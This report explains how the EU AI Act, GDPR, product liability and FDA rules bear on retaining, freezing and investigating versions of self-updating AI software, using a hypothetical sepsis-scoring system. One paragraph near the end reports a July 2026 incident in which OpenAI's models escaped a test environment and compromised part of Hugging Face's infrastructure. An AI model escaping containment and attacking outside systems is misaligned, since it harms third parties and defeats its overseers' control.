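The old versions are harder to deal with because the man's data may have influenced a hundred saved copies by October 2030, and deleting or altering them would prevent anyone from rerunning thousands of other patients' scores. The company can keep them unchanged if the weights count as anonymous. Otherwise, it would have to rely on one of the exceptions and restrict the old versions to use in investigations. If the training was unlawful, an authority can order a company to delete its models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete models it had built with users' photos.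 Such an order protects the people in the training data but also removes evidence of what the models did.

Stored memory is easier to erase because it consists of separate notes. If a patient asks a hospital's AI assistant to forget that her fast pulse is normal for her, the software can delete that note. The assistant's advice may then change the same day, so the log should record that a deletion took place and when, without repeating the note. Regulators have begun to look at such products. Ireland's Data Protection Commission reported on 4 December that it had been in contact with several global technology companies about AI agents, other personalised tools and related model training (*DPC statement on AI agents*, 2026).

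### Joint guidance on the two laws

The European Commission and the EDPB have been working on joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR. In January 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, expected the guidelines later that year. An official said in March that the guidelines would not wait for changes to the law (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*). By June a first draft could "come soon" (Roccia, *A view from Brussels*). No draft appears to have come out by early December.

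The guidelines may not settle the retention question. Roccia quotes an EDPB lawyer who named transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability among the topics. Log retention periods could come under accountability, but nobody seems to have promised that. The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would allow some sensitive data to remain in AI systems if removing it took disproportionate effort. Fazlioglu's *Mapping the Interplays with the GDPR* (2026) lists that proposal as still in the legislative process in late October.

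### A retention schedule for the sepsis software

Mondaq's *European regulators chime in on the interplay between data protection and AI* reports that European regulators advise organisations using AI products to keep a retention schedule. The periods below are illustrative.

| Record | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, every edition | 10 years after the last hospital stops using the software | Long enough however an authority counts the ten years |
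| Saved versions with their code and settings | 10 years after the company withdraws the version | An engineer can rerun old cases, and the files contain no patient records |
| Log entries for updates | The same as for the saved versions | They connect versions with dates, and staff numbers are the only personal data |
| Score, version and threshold in the patient's record | As long as the hospital keeps the record | The hospital already holds far more sensitive data about the patient |
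| Log entries for scores, with pseudonymised inputs | 5 years | Patients may discover harm late |
| List connecting codes with names | 5 years, at the hospital only | Without it nobody can find a patient's entry |
| Data extracts used for training | 1 year, then only the record codes and a fingerprint | They are the largest collection of patient data |

Versions of the system have longer retention periods than raw data because they are less sensitive and cannot be replaced. The Machinery Regulation similarly distinguishes software versions from decision data.

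Five years for the inputs is a judgement. The company could defend a shorter period if complaints almost always arrive within a year, or a longer one if patients have more time to claim damages. With five years, the investigator in October 2030 would find the score of 38, the version and the uncorrected blood result. The training extract for W39 would be gone, so the hospital would have to rebuild it from patient records that may have changed since in order to test whether a bad batch of data caused the error. The company could reduce that loss by timestamping the extracts and pseudonymising them so that it can justify keeping them longer. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft about a different kind of training data, recommend both measures.

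The schedule also needs a hold, an instruction that stops deletion when someone suspects an incident. A complaint, a request from an authority or an unexpected rise in missed sepsis cases should trigger it. California similarly requires employers to keep the relevant records until a discrimination complaint is finally resolved.

For the man with the leg wound, the hold should cover his log entry and inputs, version W39, the versions just before and after it, and any surviving training data. It should also cover the other patients' scores from that week, about 7,000 at his hospital, because they could reveal whether W39 missed similar patients. The hospital and the company each have part of this evidence, so their contract should require whoever learns of a possible incident to tell the other the same day. Because the hold covers health data, someone should review it every few months and release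 whatever the investigation no longer needs.

The system should log each automatic deletion, with the date, the type of record and the rule that applied. An investigator who finds a gap years later can then tell a scheduled deletion from a suspicious one.

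## Using the records after something goes wrong

Suppose that on Tuesday 5 June 2029 a doctor at the first hospital starts to suspect that the sepsis software contributed to the March patient's illness. Staff had sent her home on 6 March, after her score of 41 raised no alert. Two days later she came back with septic shock, and her kidneys never fully recovered. The hospital is now running version W23, and the company has six days before W24 is due to replace it on Monday.

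### The first day

A sensible order of work would be:

1. The company cancels Monday's release at this hospital. If the software adjusts its own weights, the company switches that off. The software can go on scoring patients as a locked model unless it looks too dangerous to use.
2. The company and the hospital place a hold on deletion and copy the records it covers, along with the current version.
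3. They report the incident.
4. An engineer reconstructs the decision on a separate machine.
5. The company corrects the fault, for example by returning to an older version, and looks for other patients it affected.

A short pause in learning probably does little harm. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, the unchanged model took years to become badly wrong. There is less time to act when an assistant has stored memory, because a background process may rewrite its notes overnight.

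*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* points out that findings may be challenged in court or before a regulator, so investigators need to document who has held the evidence. Whoever copies a file should note the time and the file's fingerprint.

The engineer should run tests on a copy that can neither learn nor store anything, rather than on the live system, which the tests could change. If the software learns from every case it scores, entering the March patient's data twenty times trains it on twenty more cases like hers. An assistant might save the test conversation in its notes.

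### Reporting under Article 73

Under the European Union's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following: death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it has established that a causal link is reasonably likely, and no later than these deadlines:

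| Incident | Latest report after becoming aware |
|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

A widespread infringement harms the collective interests of people in several member states. In every case, the provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

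The European Commission had to publish guidance on these duties by August 2025. It issued a draft and a reporting form that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), but apparently had not published a final version by early December 2026. The draft (*Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, 2025) lists misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as examples of incidents or malfunctions. In one of its examples of indirect harm, which resembles the March patient's case, a system wrongly rates a patient as low-risk and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.

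The draft gives a deployer 24 hours to inform the provider. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the deployer. A hospital, for example, could then have to investigate software whose weights it has never had.

The reporting duty in Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, unaffected by the 2026 amendments. Because those amendments postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, the duty has presumably applied to few systems so far.

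Article 73(10) makes an exception for medical devices, limiting their reports under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights, and the draft guidance counts only significant, large-scale breaches. A retrained version that missed sepsis far more often in one ethnic group might qualify. A single missed case would not, and the company has to report it under the Medical Devices Regulation instead. That law also sets a general reporting deadline of 15 days, shortened to 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health.

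### Whether continued learning breaks the rule on altering the system

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Article 73(6) bars "any investigation which involves altering the AI system" in a way that may affect later findings on the cause, unless the provider informs the authorities first. The Medical Devices Regulation has a nearly identical rule, so the sepsis company faces this restriction whichever law governs the report.

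Read literally, the rule would still permit Monday's update, even though it alters the model, because a scheduled update is not an investigation. The rule also seems to apply only after the provider has reported. With a 15-day deadline, the company could release two more versions at the hospital before reporting. At the pace of Cursor's Composer, which can produce a new version every five hours, it could release 72.

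The draft guidance interprets the rule more broadly, treating any change that could hamper the authorities' assessment as an alteration the provider must announce. Relevant factors include software updates to the components involved, overwritten training data, and changes to logs or decision algorithms that make it harder to reconstruct events. An update that overwrites the only copy of the suspect version would clearly count.

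The purpose of the rule suggests a test of whether an investigator can still examine the system as it was. Monday's update doesn't hinder an investigation into March if the company has saved W10 and its records, but it destroys the main evidence if the suspect version is still live and nobody has copied it. Software that learns unattended would also destroy that evidence when it learns from its next patient, although nobody decided to alter anything. The company should therefore switch off learning or save a copy before the next case, even if the rule's literal wording doesn't require it.

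Freezing the system completely would be a mistake if the live version endangers patients. Article 73(6) requires the company to inform the authorities before making this kind of change, but not to wait for their approval. The company can copy the sepsis model, notify the authorities and go back to a safer version on the same day.

### Reporting device malfunctions in the United States

For an American patient, the FDA's medical device reporting rules would generally give the company 30 calendar days to report, or five working days if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths and serious injuries. Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The AI Act's definition requires actual harm, so the American rules should lead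 to more reports of near misses.

A device malfunctions when it fails to meet its performance specifications or otherwise fails to work as intended. If the company promises that its software catches 80% of sepsis cases, one missed patient is consistent with that specification. A version that caught only 70% would fail to meet it, but nobody could tell that from a single case. Even without a malfunction, the company would have to report the March patient's injury if the software may have contributed to it.

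For each device, the American rules ask for the brand name, the unique device identifier, and a model, catalogue, serial, lot or other identifying number. They don't list the software version separately, but software supplied as a download must include its version number in the unique device identifier. The identifier does not capture an alert threshold that moves between releases. The European form for manufacturers' reports has a separate field for the software version. In both the US and Europe, the company's written description should also include the fingerprint of the weights, the alert threshold and the date of the last update.

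### Retention orders from the AI Office

The AI Office's new power to order companies to retain data could stop deletion after an incident. Under Article 75a(6)(b), in the text from the Future of Life Institute, an order can cover all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance. The power covers two groups of systems:

- systems based on a general-purpose model, if the same company or group developed both the system and the model
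- systems that form all or part of a very large online platform or search engine

The first group excludes products under Annex I, systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems from financial institutions, police and border authorities, so the power does not cover the sepsis software. It would cover a recruitment assistant if the assistant's maker also trained the underlying language model, and the maker would then report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. If an unrelated retailer used the assistant, the Office could not order the retailer to keep its logs, because the Office has authority over deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same corporate group.

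A company that disobeys an order risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Office can also impose daily penalties for certain failures, such as refusing an inspection, but disobeying a retention order isn't explicitly among them.

An order to preserve records may come too late, because a company that releases several versions a day may have deleted the relevant one before the Office hears of the incident. Saved weights probably count as "data", but the article does not explicitly allow the Office to make a company pause its system's learning. The Office's procedural rules for enforcement were still in draft when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) appeared on 19 November.

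The most prominent incident of 2026 gives little guidance on these issues. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The July incident concerned the containment of models under test, whereas an investigation into a product that had kept learning after sale would depend much more on which versions its maker had saved.

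### Liability for a product that learned after sale

The March patient can seek compensation under the European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). It makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products, including software, without proof that they were careless. As corrected in May 2026, it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so no court can have decided a case under it yet.

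Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and progress has been slow. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* reported the first adoption only around New Year 2026. A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026) reports that the German parliament held its first reading of a bill on 4 March and that the law is planned to take effect on 9 December. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

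A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. The directive's recitals add that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage has failed to do so, which seems to apply to a missed sepsis alert.

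The company could not escape liability by proving that its software was safe when first sold in 2028 and learned its mistake later. That defence fails if the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that is able to supply updates has that control. A hospital that substantially modifies the software outside the company's control and then puts it into service can become liable as a manufacturer.

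The company has a better defence if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Some member states may exclude this defence. The defence would be weak if rerunning the reference cases would have revealed the problem, because it depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the company checked.

The patient has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Her right to compensation also expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

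The ten-year limit fits adaptive systems badly. A substantial modification starts a new period, but the directive uses the definition in product safety law where there is one, and the AI Act's definition excludes pre-determined changes. On this reading, if a copy the company sold in September 2028 injures a patient in October 2038, a week after its weights were last updated, the claim under the directive would have expired before the injury. The change plan that lets the company avoid a new assessment might therefore also shorten the period in which it is liable. The patient could still argue that each version is a separate product, or sue under national rules on negligence.

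### The March patient's claim, with and without version W10

The patient has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her damage. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The court must keep the order proportionate and take trade secrets into account, and it can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable way.

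Suppose first that the company saved its versions. An engineer runs the patient's stored inputs through five of them. The table shows two possible outcomes:

| Version | In use from | Score if the update was faulty | Score if her case was always borderline |
|---|---|---|---|
| W08 | 19 February | 56 | 40 |
| W09 | 26 February | 55 | 42 |
| W10 | 5 March | 41 | 41 |
| W11 | 12 March | 43 | 44 |
| W23 | 4 June | 57 | 57 |

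In the scenario where the update was faulty, the patient's score fell by 14 points in one week, and the previous version would have raised an alert. The engineer uses the log to trace the fault to a data feed that had labelled some sepsis patients as healthy. The release test missed the problem because its cases came from the same feed. These findings are strong evidence of a defect. If the patient's injury is typical of such a defect, the court then presumes that the defect caused it. To rebut this, the company has to show, for example, that earlier antibiotics would not have helped. It cannot reduce its liability by arguing that the doctor should have noticed the signs.

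If her case was always borderline, the company is in a much stronger position. A product is not defective just because a better version comes out later, so the 57 in June is weak evidence by itself. W23 may even have learned from her March admission, which was by then labelled as sepsis and could be in its training data. The engineer can test this by retraining W23 without her record.

Suppose the company overwrote W10 on 12 March and kept only the log and the current version. The only remaining evidence is the logged score of 41 and a score of 57 from W23, which are consistent with both columns. The gap counts against the patient at first, because she has the burden of proof. She might shift that burden in one of three ways.

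A court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. This probably does not help the claimant if the company deleted the W10 weights in March as a matter of routine, because they were no longer at its disposal when she sued. If it had deleted them in July, after the hospital's warning, a court would surely be less forgiving, but it might have to rely on national rules about destroyed evidence.

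She could also show that the software did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. The recitals mention products that lack legally required means of logging, which would help her if the software had never kept a log. But no law expressly required the company to save W10, and if the hospital had lost its part of the log, the company might not be in breach.

Her best option is the rule on complexity. A court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. The log could help her show that a defect is likely. Suppose the hospital had 100 sepsis patients in the week of 5 March, and W10 missed 32 of them instead of the expected 20. If the software caught 80% of cases, so many misses would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. The company may rebut the presumption,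 but it has little evidence to use without W10.

| Surviving records | Who bears the gap in proof |
|---|---|
| Log and W10 | Neither side, at least on how W10 treated her; the rerun can settle that |
| Log only | The patient, until she shows that a defect is likely; then the company |
| W10 only | Usually the patient, unless the software lacked the required logging |
| Neither | Usually the patient, who has much less evidence that a defect is likely |

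Saving every version protects a company whose software worked properly, but it also gives patients evidence against a company whose software did not. Fear of liability alone may therefore not persuade every company to keep its old weights.

### What an affected person can ask to have explained

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. CMS's *Governance and post-market monitoring, information sharing, market surveillance* (2024) summarises the deployer's duty as providing clear and meaningful explanations on request. These must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies to systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure.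 It covers a rejected job applicant, but the March patient could use it only if her sepsis score also counted as emergency triage.

The GDPR gives people a separate right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 (case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A company could meet this requirement by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result, but not by just providing a complicated formula. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to give the information to the authority or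 court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

Neither provision mentions versions, but both concern past decisions, so the better reading is that the explanation must describe the system as it was when the decision was made. Suppose a retailer's software rejects a job applicant in March because she has only two years of experience. By June, the retrained software gives more weight to a language certificate. An explanation based on the June version might tell her to get the certificate, although it would have made no difference in March.

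To answer her correctly, the retailer needs either the March version of the software, probably from its supplier, or an explanation that the software saved at the time. The GDPR normally gives the retailer a month to reply, and software that retrains every week will change about four times in that month.

The March patient may not have the GDPR right, because it mainly covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and doctors and nurses took part in the decision to send her home. But human involvement doesn't always rule it out. The Court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. She could argue that the software effectively decided her case if staff examined only patients who triggered an alert. If that argument fails, she may still be able to claim compensation for her injury, even without a right to an explanation of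 the score. The rejected applicant has the opposite problem, because a lost job opportunity is not by itself damage under the Product Liability Directive.
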